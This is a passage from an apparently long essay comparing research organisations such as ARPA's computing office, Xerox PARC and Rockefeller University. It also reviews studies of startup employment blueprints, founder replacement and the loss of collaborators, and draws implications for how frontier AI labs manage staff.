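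Four men led ARPA's computing office in its first eleven years: J. C. R. Licklider from 1962, Ivan Sutherland from 1964, Robert Taylor from 1966 and Lawrence Roberts from 1969 to 1973. Bell Labs took 34 years, until 1959, to reach its fourth president. Yet the ARPA office's best-known project continued after all four men had left. ARPA began planning a network of computers in 1966, awarded the main contract to the company Bolt Beranek and Newman in 1968 and connected the first machines a year later. The network had 15 nodes by 1971. In the early 1980s it switched to TCP/IP, the rules for exchanging data that the internet still uses.

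The work survived these changes because most of the people doing it stayed at their universities and contractors, which kept the equipment and know-how and published much of what they learned. The managers also came from the same small community, so each new manager already knew the researchers and shared many of their aims. Licklider had worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman before he joined ARPA. Roberts had connected two distant computers in an ARPA-funded experiment in 1965, before he took charge of building the network. Robert Kahn helped design the network's hardware at Bolt Beranek and Newman, then moved to ARPA in 1972, where he began the work that led to TCP/IP.

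This continuity had drawbacks. Much of the money went to a few favoured centres, such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and researchers elsewhere had less chance of getting any. Recruiting managers from the community they would fund also limited the fresh thinking that short terms were supposed to bring.

The community didn't control its income either. In 1969 Congress required military research to have a direct connection with a military purpose, and over the next few years the office became stricter about funding open-ended work. The agency merged the computing office into a larger one in 1986, but the agency still limits how long its managers serve.

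A frontier AI lab could not easily copy this arrangement. ARPA's projects could continue after a manager left because other people were doing the research and publishing it. A commercial lab keeps many of its methods secret, so when the head of a training programme leaves, no outside community can supply what that person knew.

### Xerox PARC

Robert Taylor left ARPA in 1969 and worked briefly at the University of Utah. In 1970 Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) with money from photocopiers, a market that its patents then protected. PARC hired Taylor to build up its computer science laboratory. Because he lacked a research record in computing, he was at first officially second in command, but he did much of the recruiting, and many of his recruits came from ARPA's community. He knew from ARPA who the best young computer scientists were, and many of them were worried about their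 military funding.

Michael Hiltzik's history *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) describes how Taylor ran the laboratory. Taylor kept it small, with almost no layers of management. A candidate had to give a talk and meet most of the staff, and Taylor wanted nearly everyone in favour before he made an offer. At a compulsory weekly meeting, one researcher presented an idea and the rest attacked it. When two people disagreed, Taylor tried to get each to explain the other's position to that person's satisfaction, even if neither changed his mind.

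He also wanted researchers to build systems that they would use every day. The whole laboratory used the Alto, a personal computer from 1973, and the staff linked their Altos with Ethernet, a local network invented there. The designers found faults quickly because they ran into them in their own work. The LMB's shared equipment had a similar effect, since when one group improved a tool, the others could soon use the improved version.

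Taylor's methods attracted researchers to PARC, but Xerox was less effective at keeping them. Robert Metcalfe, who had led the work on Ethernet, left and founded the networking company 3Com in 1979. Larry Tesler went to Apple in 1980 and Charles Simonyi to Microsoft in 1981. John Warnock and Charles Geschke started Adobe in 1982 after Xerox would not release their printing language as an open product. Taylor resigned in 1983 after a dispute with PARC's director, and many of the laboratory's leading researchers followed him to the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation.

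That last departure closely resembles the danger in Rajan and Zingales's watchmaker example. The researchers had learned to work together under Taylor, and he could take this team-specific capital to any employer willing to buy the equipment. Those who left earlier did so mostly because Xerox was slow to sell what they had made, and higher pay alone might not have kept them.

### Did Xerox fail to profit from PARC?

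*Fumbling the Future*, a 1988 book by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, makes the usual argument that Xerox invented the personal computer and then ignored it. Xerox did not release a commercial version, the Star, until 1981. A single workstation cost about $16,000, and customers needed several of them and a network. IBM launched its own personal computer the same year, starting at $1,565.

Hiltzik thought this verdict too harsh. Gary Starkweather developed the laser printer at PARC. Xerox began selling it in 1977 and earned billions of dollars from it, many times what PARC had cost. Laser printers suited a company that already made copiers and had people to sell and repair them. A cheap computer needed different factories and shops, and Xerox had little reason to think it would be good at running either.

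In research published in 2002, Henry Chesbrough followed 35 companies that grew out of Xerox's laboratories. The combined stock-market value of those that went public eventually exceeded Xerox's own. But a few companies accounted for most of that value, and the successful ones usually made their money in a way that Xerox had not planned. Adobe, for example, first meant to sell complete publishing systems but prospered by licensing software to printer makers. Xerox could therefore have kept all 35 projects and still have earned much less from them than the founders did.

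Xerox's failure was narrower than the legend suggests, since it profited from research that suited its existing business but had no reliable way to use the rest. Kelly's systems engineers and branch laboratories had addressed that problem at Bell Labs, where the parent company was also the main customer. Even there the method had limits, since Bell Labs' managers saw no value in ARPA's network.

PARC carried on after its famous researchers left. Xerox made it a separate subsidiary in 2002 and donated it to the research institute SRI International in 2023. Xerox had lost its dominance of the copier market long before then. It settled an antitrust case in 1975 by agreeing to license its patents, and Japanese competitors soon sold cheaper machines.

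### What the four have in common

| | Bell Labs | LMB | ARPA's computing office | Xerox PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Telephone bills, then AT&T's budget | Medical Research Council | US defence budget | Xerox's profits |
| Firmness of the commitment | Standing levy until 1984 | Five-year blocks | Subject to Congress each year | Subject to company budgets |
| Leaders | Long-serving insiders | Long-serving insiders | Replaced every two to four years | Taylor for 13 years, at first unofficially |
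| Route from research to use | AT&T's factories and network | Publication, industry and new companies | Universities and contractors | Xerox's printers, and people who left |

Neither long-serving leaders nor low staff turnover was common to all four organisations. Leaders of ARPA's computing office did not stay long, and PARC did its best work in roughly a decade and then lost the people responsible. Only Bell Labs and the LMB had money promised for years ahead. They have also lasted longest, although Bell Labs has been much diminished since the levy that supported it ended.

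All four had one dominant funder that let technically expert managers decide whom to back. Those managers chose people first and gave them wide freedom in how they worked, within a field the funder cared about. The researchers also worked on a common object, whether a telephone network, a set of microscopes or a computer that everyone used.

Each organisation was also lucky in its timing. Kelly recruited when universities could not afford to, and Taylor recruited when computer scientists feared losing their military grants. Electronics, molecular biology and computing were young fields with large discoveries still to make. A laboratory with the same rules might have achieved much less in an older field, or in a year when every competitor was hiring. Frontier AI labs also work in a young field, but they must compete fiercely for staff.

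These four cases cannot show which of these features caused the success, because they were chosen for having succeeded. They also overlap, since Taylor helped to run two of them and staffed PARC largely from the community that ARPA had funded. They need to be compared with organisations that had the same advantages and did little with them. Telephone companies in other countries would be a good place to start. Many were state monopolies with an income as safe as AT&T's, yet Gertner observes that they did not invest in the kind of fundamental research that Kelly supported. A secure income was therefore clearly not enough to produce Bell Labs, though it may have been necessary.

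## Comparisons across many research organisations

The historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth and his colleagues spent more than a decade comparing about 200 biomedical research organisations of widely varying success in twentieth-century Britain, France, Germany and the United States. In *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002), Hollingsworth explained their method and applied it to Rockefeller University in New York, which had made more major discoveries than any other organisation they studied.

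### How Hollingsworth counted discoveries

Hollingsworth defined a major discovery as a finding or method that gave scientists in many fields a new way of thinking about a problem. He relied largely on prize committees to identify these discoveries, counting work that won a Nobel Prize in medicine, a Nobel Prize in chemistry with high relevance to biology, or one of four other prizes, including the Royal Society's Copley Medal and the American Lasker Prize. For the years up to 1940, he also counted work that reached a Nobel committee's shortlist or received ten nominations over three different years. The Nobel archives stay closed for 50 years, so he could not do the same for later work.

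Using several prizes meant that a discovery could count without a Nobel Prize. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two younger colleagues at Rockefeller published evidence that genes are made of DNA. Avery never won a Nobel Prize, but the discovery counts because he received the Copley Medal in 1945.

The researchers then used archives and interviews to work out how each organisation operated when its scientists made their discoveries. They recorded its independence from outside authorities, its ability to change fields, the range of sciences it covered and how sharply it separated them into departments. They also recorded how often scientists in different fields talked to each other, what its leaders did, and how much it relied on hierarchy and standard rules.

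As a control group, they studied organisations with excellent reputations whose scientists had rarely made a major discovery. This partly corrects for survivorship bias. If the control laboratories had also given their scientists long communal lunches, for example, the lunches could not explain why Rockefeller did better.

### What the successful organisations had in common

Organisations that repeatedly made major discoveries could appoint whom they liked and move quickly into new fields. They employed people from a moderate range of sciences who met often. Their leaders could see where science was heading, raise money for it, recruit well, and criticise work rigorously without discouraging people. The control organisations tended to manage budgets and research programmes centrally and to have many separate departments, which hired narrow specialists. Some covered so many fields that their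 scientists could not follow one another's work. These problems were worst in very large organisations.

Lunch customs at different institutions show why a research organisation should cover a moderate range of sciences. Rockefeller's dining room had tables for eight, small enough for a single conversation, and everyone worked in biomedicine or a related science. Avery, a physician with no formal training in chemistry, ate there with some of the world's best protein chemists. At Oxford and Cambridge colleges, scientists dined with archaeologists and classicists, and discussing one's work was bad manners because many people at the table would not have understood it.

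Heinze, Shapira and colleagues (2009) report in *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* that only 28 of the 128 American organisations in the sample made two or more major discoveries in the first half of the century.

Money does not seem to explain the difference. John D. Rockefeller first pledged $200,000 over ten years, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, and added many millions later. But the Phipps Institute in Philadelphia, the Memorial Institute for Infectious Diseases in Chicago and the Carnegie Institution in Washington also had rich founders. Hollingsworth concluded that money was necessary but mattered less than structure, people and leadership. However, he did not compare the institutes' budgets, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

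### Rockefeller University under eight heads

Simon Flexner, a pathologist, directed what was then the Rockefeller Institute from 1901 to 1935. He divided it into laboratories instead of academic departments, and he closed each laboratory when the permanent scientist in charge left, which made room for a new field. Senior American professors would not risk joining a new institute, so he hired many immigrants, who were less attached to the usual boundaries between disciplines. From 1910 a board of eminent scientists read regular reports from every laboratory and approved all permanent appointments. Flexner was patient with difficult work, and told one young scientist who was changing fields that he would expect nothing from him for at least two years.

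He gave permanent posts to about one in twenty of his junior scientists and kept almost all of his senior ones. The other juniors left after a few years, often with a year's salary to make them more attractive to their next employer. Only one permanent scientist had resigned by the mid-1930s, and he came back, although the institute paid no more than good universities did. The institute therefore had the steady supply of newcomers that was beneficial in March's simulation, without the loss of senior people and their teams that worried Rajan and Zingales.

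Herbert Gasser, a physiologist from Cornell's medical college, took over during the Depression and stayed until 1953. In 1939 the institute spent 23% more than its income, and its scientific staff fell from 134 in 1935 to 105 in 1941. Gasser still shifted its emphasis from infectious diseases towards nerves, proteins and cells. He also relaxed Flexner's rule about closing laboratories. When the protein chemist Max Bergmann died in 1944, Gasser asked two of Bergmann's young colleagues, Stanford Moore and William Stein, to stay and work on almost anything they liked in biochemistry. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1972. Gasser did the same for a group of young cell biologists, whose work also led to a Nobel Prize. Hollingsworth acknowledged that Avery's work on DNA, perhaps the institute's greatest achievement, had little to do with Gasser's leadership.

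By the early 1950s so many other organisations were doing good biomedical research that the trustees considered closing the institute. Detlev Bronk argued against this, became its head in 1953 and turned it into a small graduate university. By 1968 the number of permanent professors had risen from 21 to 51 and the scientific staff from 99 to 303. Federal grants helped pay for this growth, and laboratories became larger and more inward-looking. Many started their own discussion groups, fewer people came to the weekly lecture, and the staff no longer all ate lunch together. The trustees had abolished the scientific board in 1953, and Hollingsworth thought later appointments were less consistently excellent.

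Bronk's successor, the physicist Frederick Seitz, inherited serious financial problems and had to reverse some of the expansion. Professors who had had little say in running the university now wanted to help decide what to cut. Joshua Lederberg, who succeeded Seitz in 1978, removed some layers of administration and recruited Paul Greengard, a future Nobel laureate, but he too was short of money. Other universities were giving talented young scientists their own laboratories, which Rockefeller seldom did. By 1990 the average age of its tenured professors was 58, and it had hired only one senior scientist from outside in five years.

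David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had run a successful institute affiliated with MIT, arrived in 1990 and set out to let more young scientists run laboratories. The university already had a fellowship programme that did this for a few, as Spector, in *Rockefeller University Fellowships Encourage Diversity*, reported shortly before he took office. The academic senate approved his proposals almost unanimously. But a sizeable minority of professors had opposed his appointment because of how he had handled a dispute over a paper he had co-written, and he resigned in late 1991. (A federal panel later found that the allegations of misconduct against his co-author could not be proven.)

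Torsten Wiesel, a neurobiologist who had joined the university in 1983, continued the policy with much less conflict. In his first few years, scientists without tenure became heads of twenty new laboratories. He involved professors and trustees in a common plan, grouped the laboratories around seven research centres and raised about $135 million. The two presidents had similar aims but very different results, probably mainly because the professors trusted Wiesel. He also benefited from a stronger economy. Arnold Levine, a cancer researcher from Princeton, took over a financially sound university in 1998. The university is now 125 years old, and Richard Lifton is its president, according to Rockefeller University's *125 years of ‘science for the benefit of humanity’*.

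Seven of Rockefeller's eight heads up to Levine came from outside, and the eighth, Wiesel, had been there for less than ten years. Hollingsworth believed outsiders had helped the organisation avoid inertia. Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology did well under long-serving insiders, so neither hiring outsiders nor promoting insiders can be essential. All three organisations chose accomplished scientists. At Rockefeller, six of the eight had made major discoveries by Hollingsworth's definition, and the other two had been president of the National Academy of Sciences.

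### Judging leaders with hindsight

Several of Rockefeller's prizes came decades after the work. Peyton Rous reported in 1911 that a virus could cause cancer in chickens, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 1966. The cell biologist Albert Claude left Rockefeller in 1949 and won his in 1974. Counting prizes by the year they were awarded would make Seitz's years of deficits look exceptionally productive. Hollingsworth avoided this error by tracing each discovery to the time and place of the work. His measure still missed recent discoveries that had not yet won a prize, so an organisation could be in decline for twenty years before the measure showed it. Comparing early heads with later ones is also risky, because he counted near misses only before 1940 and some of the prizes did not exist until later.

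A more serious problem is that the researchers knew which organisations had succeeded when they judged the leaders. Flexner could be harsh and coldly blunt, and he encouraged Michael Heidelberger, later known as the father of quantitative immunochemistry, to leave. If the institute had failed, a historian could have used the same facts as evidence of bad management. Hollingsworth also had a lot of help from people at Rockefeller, including all five living presidents, who had reason to think well of it. In a fairer test, people who did not know the results would rate each organisation from records made at the time. Size, the number of departments and the source of funds are less open to this bias than "strategic vision", so the findings about them deserve more confidence.

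Some of the traits may also result from success. A laboratory with several famous discoveries can raise money more easily and resist outside interference, which would make it look autonomous and flexible.

### Smaller groups and steady money

Heinze and colleagues studied more recent work and chose their cases differently. They asked 185 experts to name highly creative research in nanotechnology and human genetics, and received more than 400 nominations. They combined these with lists of prizewinners, chose twenty research groups in Europe and the United States, and conducted 44 interviews between 2005 and 2007.

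The groups typically had six to eight researchers at the time of their main achievement, and some had only two or three. Small size was highly influential in fifteen of the twenty cases, because leaders of small groups could still do research and talk to everyone. Dependable funding that did not rely on outside grants was highly important in eight cases and had some influence in seven more. Half of the achievements came from scientists early in their careers. The interviews contained no evidence that competing to recruit established mid-career researchers had encouraged creative work, which is a reason for caution about the large sums AI labs spend on hiring from one another.

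All twenty groups were successful, so the case studies cannot show how many small, well-funded groups achieved nothing. The finding about size has some independent support from a UNESCO study of more than 1,200 research groups in six countries, published in 1979. Performance per person fell markedly once a group had more than about four to six members. Success can also make a group lose the advantage of small size. Several of Heinze's groups grew after their main achievement, and one leader had not personally done an experiment in seven years.

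Heinze and colleagues also found that help from other organisations mattered more than earlier research had suggested. Groups often got specialised data or materials from outside, while colleagues in the same building gave them broader ideas and skills.

Some biological projects, such as sequencing the human genome, needed large coordinated teams instead of small groups. The Wellcome Sanger Institute in England, a major contributor to the genome project, has its work reviewed by programme rather than by individual scientist. Bradke, Maartens and Teichmann argue in *Key attributes of successful research institutes* that this makes large common projects easier. Training a frontier model is more like sequencing the genome than like Avery's experiments.

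The cost of computing power makes it even harder for AI labs to copy Rockefeller. Flexner could wait two years for a result because a young scientist and a lab bench were cheap. At the price Google has agreed to pay SpaceX, a small group using 1,000 chips for two years would cost about $200 million before salaries. Its managers would probably want results sooner, and other teams would want the chips.

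### Large companies and science

Four of Heinze's twenty groups did their main work in the basic research laboratories of large companies, which offered good equipment, stable jobs and steady funding. Only one was still in such a laboratory at the time of the interviews.

*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) showed how widespread this retreat was. It followed 4,068 publicly listed American companies that did research and development and had at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. Their employees wrote or co-wrote 452,297 scientific articles. Newer companies that published little accounted for a significant part of the decline in publishing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly. The decline was clearest in high-quality articles and affected a broad range of industries, though possibly not biotechnology.

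The companies' patents relied on science as much as before, and the science behind them was no older, but the companies gained less from doing the research themselves. Arora and colleagues used share prices and the prices paid for whole companies to estimate that the value of a company's scientific research fell, while the value of its patents held up. *Killing the Golden Goose* (2015), an earlier version of the article, linked the change to globalisation and to companies working in fewer lines of business. A company with few products has fewer ways to use an unexpected discovery, as Xerox found with the personal computer.

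An essay that Caixin (2019) published in Chinese translation doubted that the rush to hire machine-learning experts would revive corporate research. It predicted that universities would remain the main source of ideas for new inventions, because companies find long-term research hard to manage. This prediction has held up poorly in AI, where companies now run all the leading labs. The essay's claim that large established companies depend on inventions from outside has held up better. Google bought DeepMind, and Microsoft got early access to leading models by investing in OpenAI.

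Counting articles would be a poor way to track AI labs' commitment to research today. Arora and colleagues concluded that changes in publishing habits were unlikely to be the main cause of the decline they found. But frontier labs are now secretive, so a lab that published less might be doing more research than before.

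## Startups followed over many years

Hollingsworth knew which organisations had succeeded before he judged how they worked. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994, largely avoided this problem. Its researchers visited young technology companies in Silicon Valley, recorded how each managed its staff, and followed them until June 2001 to see how they fared.

The researchers looked for companies that had at least ten employees and were no more than ten years old. In 1994 they found 676 and wrote to 250, of which 109 took part. Later rounds brought the total to more than 170. The typical company was already six years old at the first visit, so the project missed companies that had failed in their first few years and reduced survivorship bias without removing it.

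### Five employment blueprints

The researchers asked a founder of each company whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) sorted the answers by what would attach employees to the company, how it would select them, and how it would control their work. Of the 36 possible combinations, five coherent ones stood out, which they called employment blueprints.

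| Blueprint | What attaches staff | How the company selects them | How it controls their work | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards, with much autonomy | 13 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task at hand | Colleagues and company culture | 49 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with colleagues | Colleagues and company culture | 11 |
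| Bureaucratic | Challenging work and chances to develop | Qualifications for a particular role | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocratic | Pay | Skills for set tasks | Direct supervision | 5 |

The other 70 of the 156 founders in the table's sample gave answers that matched none of the five blueprints. The star blueprint resembles academic science and was most common in medical and research companies. The commitment blueprint owed much to the reputation of Hewlett-Packard, which people in Silicon Valley admired for treating its staff like a family.

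The categories depend partly on the researchers' judgement. When an answer was unclear, they chose defaults that together made up the engineering blueprint, so that group probably includes some founders who had no clear plan. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an early report on 100 of the companies, used only four blueprints, including one called "factory".

A blueprint also records what leaders said they wanted, which may differ from what they did. *Walking the Talk* (Burton and O'Reilly, 2004) examined both the values and the practices of the commitment approach. Companies were more likely to go public and less likely to fail if their leaders held those values, or if the companies used practices such as investing in training and sharing profits. The benefits tended to be greater when a company had both.

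### Changing the blueprint and losing staff

By the time of the visit, nearly half of the companies had moved away from their founder's blueprint. Baron and colleagues obtained annual turnover figures for 101 companies, mostly for 1991 to 1994. On average, 13% of a company's staff left each year.

In their simplest comparison, the researchers counted how many of the blueprint's three elements had changed. They predicted annual turnover of about 7% for a company that had changed none and 21% for one that had changed all three. If these rates continued for four years, the first company would keep about 76% of its original staff and the second about 39%. The article mistakenly gives the gap in annual turnover as 3.92 percentage points, when it is about 14. The researchers analysed the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two roots instead of squaring each root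 before subtracting.

Controlling for each company's size, age, industry and funding barely changed the estimated effect. Companies that changed their chief executive also lost more people, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the blueprint. A new leader who kept the old way of managing people apparently caused little extra turnover.

The employees who left seem to have been the long-serving ones. For each element of the blueprint that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, even after adjusting for the company's age. Such losses may be especially harmful. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) found that losing an employee who joined in a startup's first year harms the company for at least ten years. Among the 54 Stanford companies with complete figures,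 those with higher turnover had slower revenue growth over the following two years. If newcomers brought the benefit that March's simulation predicts, it was too small or too slow to show up in these figures.

Companies that began as bureaucracies and stayed that way had low turnover, which surprised the researchers because Silicon Valley's engineers were thought to dislike bureaucracy. Companies that kept any other blueprint did not have significantly lower turnover. Baron and colleagues suggested that the founders of the bureaucracies had planned for growth from the start and hired people who could work in a larger, more formal company.

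The researchers did not know exactly when each blueprint had changed, so reverse causation is possible. A company that was losing staff might have changed its methods to keep them. Baron and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because turnover was especially high at companies that had become autocratic, and a company trying to keep its staff would probably not make that change. But a chief executive in a crisis might take direct control anyway, so their argument is not decisive.

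### Survival and market value

The project's final study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), dealt with part of this problem by looking only at what happened after the visit. It directly tested the theory of inertia by comparing the effect of changing the blueprint with that of appointing a chief executive from outside the company.

They measured the risk of failure as a hazard rate, the chance that a company still operating will fail in the next short period, such as a month. Small differences in this rate add up over the years. At a hazard of 2% a year, about 90% of companies survive for five years, but at 6% only about 73% do. Of the 154 companies in this part of the study, 28 failed, by closing, disappearing or being sold in obvious distress.

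| Change by the time of the visit | Companies | Hazard of failure, compared with no change | Monthly growth in market value after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 33 | 3.3 times as high | 5% lower |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times as high (not significant) | 1% lower (not significant) |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times as high | 3% lower |

A changed blueprint therefore looks much more dangerous than a new chief executive, but the small number of companies makes both estimates uncertain. The range for a changed blueprint runs from about 1.2 to about 9 times the normal hazard. The second group had only 18 companies, so an outside chief executive could have greatly reduced the hazard or more than quadrupled it. The study gives fairly good evidence that changing the blueprint went with failure, but only weak evidence that hiring an outsider is safe.

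The figures for market value come from the 42 companies that went public after the visit. Hannan and colleagues calculated that a gap of 5% a month would leave a company with a stable blueprint worth 5.8 times as much after three years as one that had changed. This ratio is probably too high even on their own estimates, because in their equation companies that fall behind catch up slightly each month. Allowing for this reduces the ratio to about 3.6. Their abstract also reports that outside chief executives slowed growth in market value, but the estimate for companies that changed only their chief executive was not statistically significant.

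Neither change clearly affected a company's chance of going public, but the original blueprint did. Companies with commitment founders went public at about three times the rate of those with engineering founders. None of the commitment companies failed, but there were only about eleven of them. Even if every company in the study had had an 18% chance of failing, a group of eleven would have had no failures about one time in nine.

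Companies that changed their blueprint under existing leaders did slightly worse on the stock market than those that also brought in an outsider. Hannan and colleagues suggested that employees feel more betrayed when the people who hired them change the terms. Baron and colleagues had found a similar pattern in turnover, though it fell just short of statistical significance. If the pattern is real, a founder who stays to reorganise a company may face more resentment than a newcomer who makes the same changes.

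### Companies already in trouble

A company that is running out of money has good reason to manage its staff more strictly and replace its chief executive. It is also more likely to fail whatever it does. Both changes would then be correlated with failure even if neither caused it.

Hannan's account makes this a serious possibility for the blueprints. He told Rigoglioso (2007) that changes in how companies managed employees were "frequently made as a cost-cutting measure", and some founders and chief executives described pressure from investors during a financial crisis. The researchers allowed for revenue and venture capital, which is money that specialist investors put into young companies in return for shares. In the study of turnover, they also allowed for redundancies, large losses and lawsuits, but they could not allow for every problem that a chief executive knew about.

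They had a better argument that changing the blueprint itself hurt the listed companies. Companies that had changed their blueprint were worth about as much on the first day of trading as similar ones that had not, and fell behind only later. If hidden troubles had caused both the change and the later decline, investors should have noticed at least some of those troubles by then. This argument does not apply to companies that failed before going public.

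Success can also lead to a change of leader. In 2003 Noam Wasserman, who studied founders at Harvard Business School, argued that investors sometimes replace the founder of a fast-growing company because they doubt the founder can run a larger one. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Jing Chen and Peter Thompson found signs of both kinds of replacement among 4,172 Danish startups. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster, so an average across all of them would hide both differences.

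### Should founders keep control?

Founders who need outside money often have to give investors board seats, which may later let the investors dismiss them. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Wasserman measured this trade-off in 6,130 American startups. Founders could keep the chief executive's job, control of the board, both or neither, and each one they kept was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower.

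Wasserman's explanation was that founders have to give up control to get the money and experienced managers that make a company valuable. But investors may also pay more for a company because they will control it, and the founder of an unpromising company may keep control because no one wants to invest. Some companies, such as Anthropic, give founders special shares to try to avoid the trade-off between control and value.

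Harald Fischer and Timothy Pollock reached a more favourable view of founders in *Effects of Social Capital and Power on Surviving Transformational Change* (2004). They found that companies that had just listed on the stock market were less likely to fail over the next five years if a founder was chief executive. This does not directly contradict Wasserman, because a company can be worth less and still be less likely to fail. The founders in their study were also probably better managers than most, because they had kept their jobs through years in which investors could often have replaced them.

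Comparing companies that kept their founders with companies that did not always leaves this doubt. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) therefore uses changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after leaving. These changes affect how easily founders can be replaced but do not depend on how well each company is doing. When a state enforces the agreements more strictly, a startup finds it harder to hire an experienced executive from another company, so its founder is more likely to stay.

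Ewens and Marx collected data on 11,929 American startups with venture capital. About 15% of them replaced at least one founder. Almost 40% of the replaced founders appear to have stayed at the company in another role. Fourteen states changed their non-compete laws during the study, some making them stricter and others looser.

For example, suppose a stricter law reduces the share of startups that replace a founder by 5 percentage points and the share that eventually do well by 2 points. If the law affects success only through replacements, then 5 fewer replacements per 100 startups caused 2 fewer successes, so replacing a founder raises the chance of success by 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percentage points.

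In a plain comparison in the *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”*, Ewens and Marx found that startups that replaced a founder were 6 percentage points less likely to list on the stock market or find a buyer at an attractive price. When they used the changes in the law to estimate the effect, startups that replaced a founder were 42 percentage points more likely to do so. This supports the idea that startups in trouble replace their founders more often, which makes replacement look harmful when it helps. The benefit was larger when the founder held a top job or left the company completely.

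The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. The statistical uncertainty runs from about 11 to 73 points, and another version of the calculation gives 90 points, which is hard to believe. Non-compete laws may also affect startups in other ways, for example by making it harder to hire engineers. In the simple example, if such an effect accounted for just half a point of the fall in successes, the true benefit would be 30 points instead of 40. (Ewens also advises and invests in Correlation Ventures, the investment firm that supplied the data.)

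The method also measures the effect only on startups whose decision to replace a founder depended on whether they could find a suitable successor. It cannot show what would happen if investors dismissed a founder they had strong reasons to keep.

*Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) found that losing a senior manager harmed young British companies. The study used a government policy that supported businesses in particular areas, which gave managers elsewhere better opportunities to leave. Managers who leave for a better opportunity may be the ones a company wants to keep, and their departure leaves a gap that nobody planned for, as do the founder deaths that Becker and Hvide studied in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*. Investors who replace a founder, by contrast, have usually chosen a successor. The studies are therefore more consistent than their main findings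 suggest. Replacing a founder can help when the company has found someone more suitable, but losing an important manager unexpectedly usually hurts.

### Can a company change direction without its founder?

In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (*Organization Science*), J. Daniel Kim and Minjae Kim used government records on American startups and found that companies generally became less likely to change after a founder left. Yet investors often replace a founder because they want the company to change direction.

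Their explanation is that a founder is unusually able to bring together the people and money that a major change requires. A new chief executive may see that the company needs a different product but lack the authority to persuade the staff. J. Daniel Kim told Knowledge at Wharton, in *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, that investors should not assume that dismissing a founder will help a company.

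This complicates March's case for newcomers, because their ideas help an organisation only if they can get others to act on them. It is also compatible with Ewens and Marx's result. Many startups may need an experienced manager to carry out the existing plan well, and being less able to change direction would do them little harm. It could harm a frontier AI lab much more, because the best technical approach may change within a year or two.

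### From startups to AI labs

The Stanford companies resembled today's AI labs in several ways. Skilled engineers were scarce, competitors were close by, and changing employers was easy. The companies paid people partly in shares, and their founders often had strong ideas about how to treat staff.

The companies in the turnover study were also much smaller, with a median of about 40 employees, while OpenAI has about 4,500. In a company of 40, most people know the founders, who may have hired them personally. In a lab with thousands of staff, most employees know the founders' promises only secondhand, so breaking those promises might cause fewer departures. The early researchers who heard the promises directly may still leave, and they are probably among the hardest to replace.

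Very fast growth also makes turnover harder to interpret. If a lab triples its staff in a year and nobody leaves, two thirds of its employees will have been there for less than a year. A drop in the share of long-serving staff therefore doesn't show that early researchers are leaving, and that group has to be followed separately.

A lab that grows this fast can hardly avoid becoming more formal. Hannan warned that bureaucratic and autocratic methods work better in larger companies, but that moving to them from a star or commitment blueprint is dangerous. This could matter for AI labs, many of which began by hiring exceptional researchers and giving them great freedom. However, only one star company and no commitment companies in the Stanford data became bureaucracies. Twelve of the 49 engineering companies did, and that change seems to have driven away fewer people.

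The findings on replacing founders may be even harder to apply to frontier AI labs. In Ewens and Marx's data, the new executives came most often from IBM, Oracle and Hewlett-Packard, which employed many experienced managers. Very few people have run a frontier AI lab, and most of them already work for a competitor.

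## Natural experiments on losing scientists, teammates and founders

A sudden death is a natural experiment, unlike an investor's decision to replace a founder. Economists have therefore studied the deaths of scientists, inventors and founders, and a mass dismissal by the Nazi government, to measure how much other people's work depends on one person.

### Scientists whose collaborator died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They came from a group of 10,349 scientists whom the researchers had selected for their large grants, heavily cited papers, patents, National Academy of Sciences membership or early-career awards.

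The 112 eminent scientists who died had written papers with 5,267 members of American medical schools, about 47 each. The researchers paired nearly all of these co-authors with scientists whose eminent co-author was still alive. The members of each pair were at a similar career stage and had been publishing at a similar rate, so the death probably caused any gap that opened between them afterward.

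After the scientist died, co-authors' yearly output fell by about 8%, with papers in widely cited journals given more weight. The gap became statistically significant after three or four years and showed no sign of closing. Output still fell by about 5% when papers written with the scientist were excluded, so the end of joint work explains only part of the loss.

Most of the co-authors had not been close partners of the dead scientist. On average they had written fewer than three papers together, the last one nine years before the death. Co-authors who had written ten or more papers with the scientist did not do significantly worse than the others, but those who worked on similar subjects did. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose subjects were closest, and about 6% for the rest. The article gives 12.2%, which seems to describe the gap between the two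 groups. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. The researchers found no sign that the co-authors had depended on the dead scientist's connections to get grants, although they couldn't rule out help with journal editors.

Co-authors at the same institution fared no worse than those elsewhere. Working nearby may still matter, because the institution may have given the survivors extra help or laboratory space.

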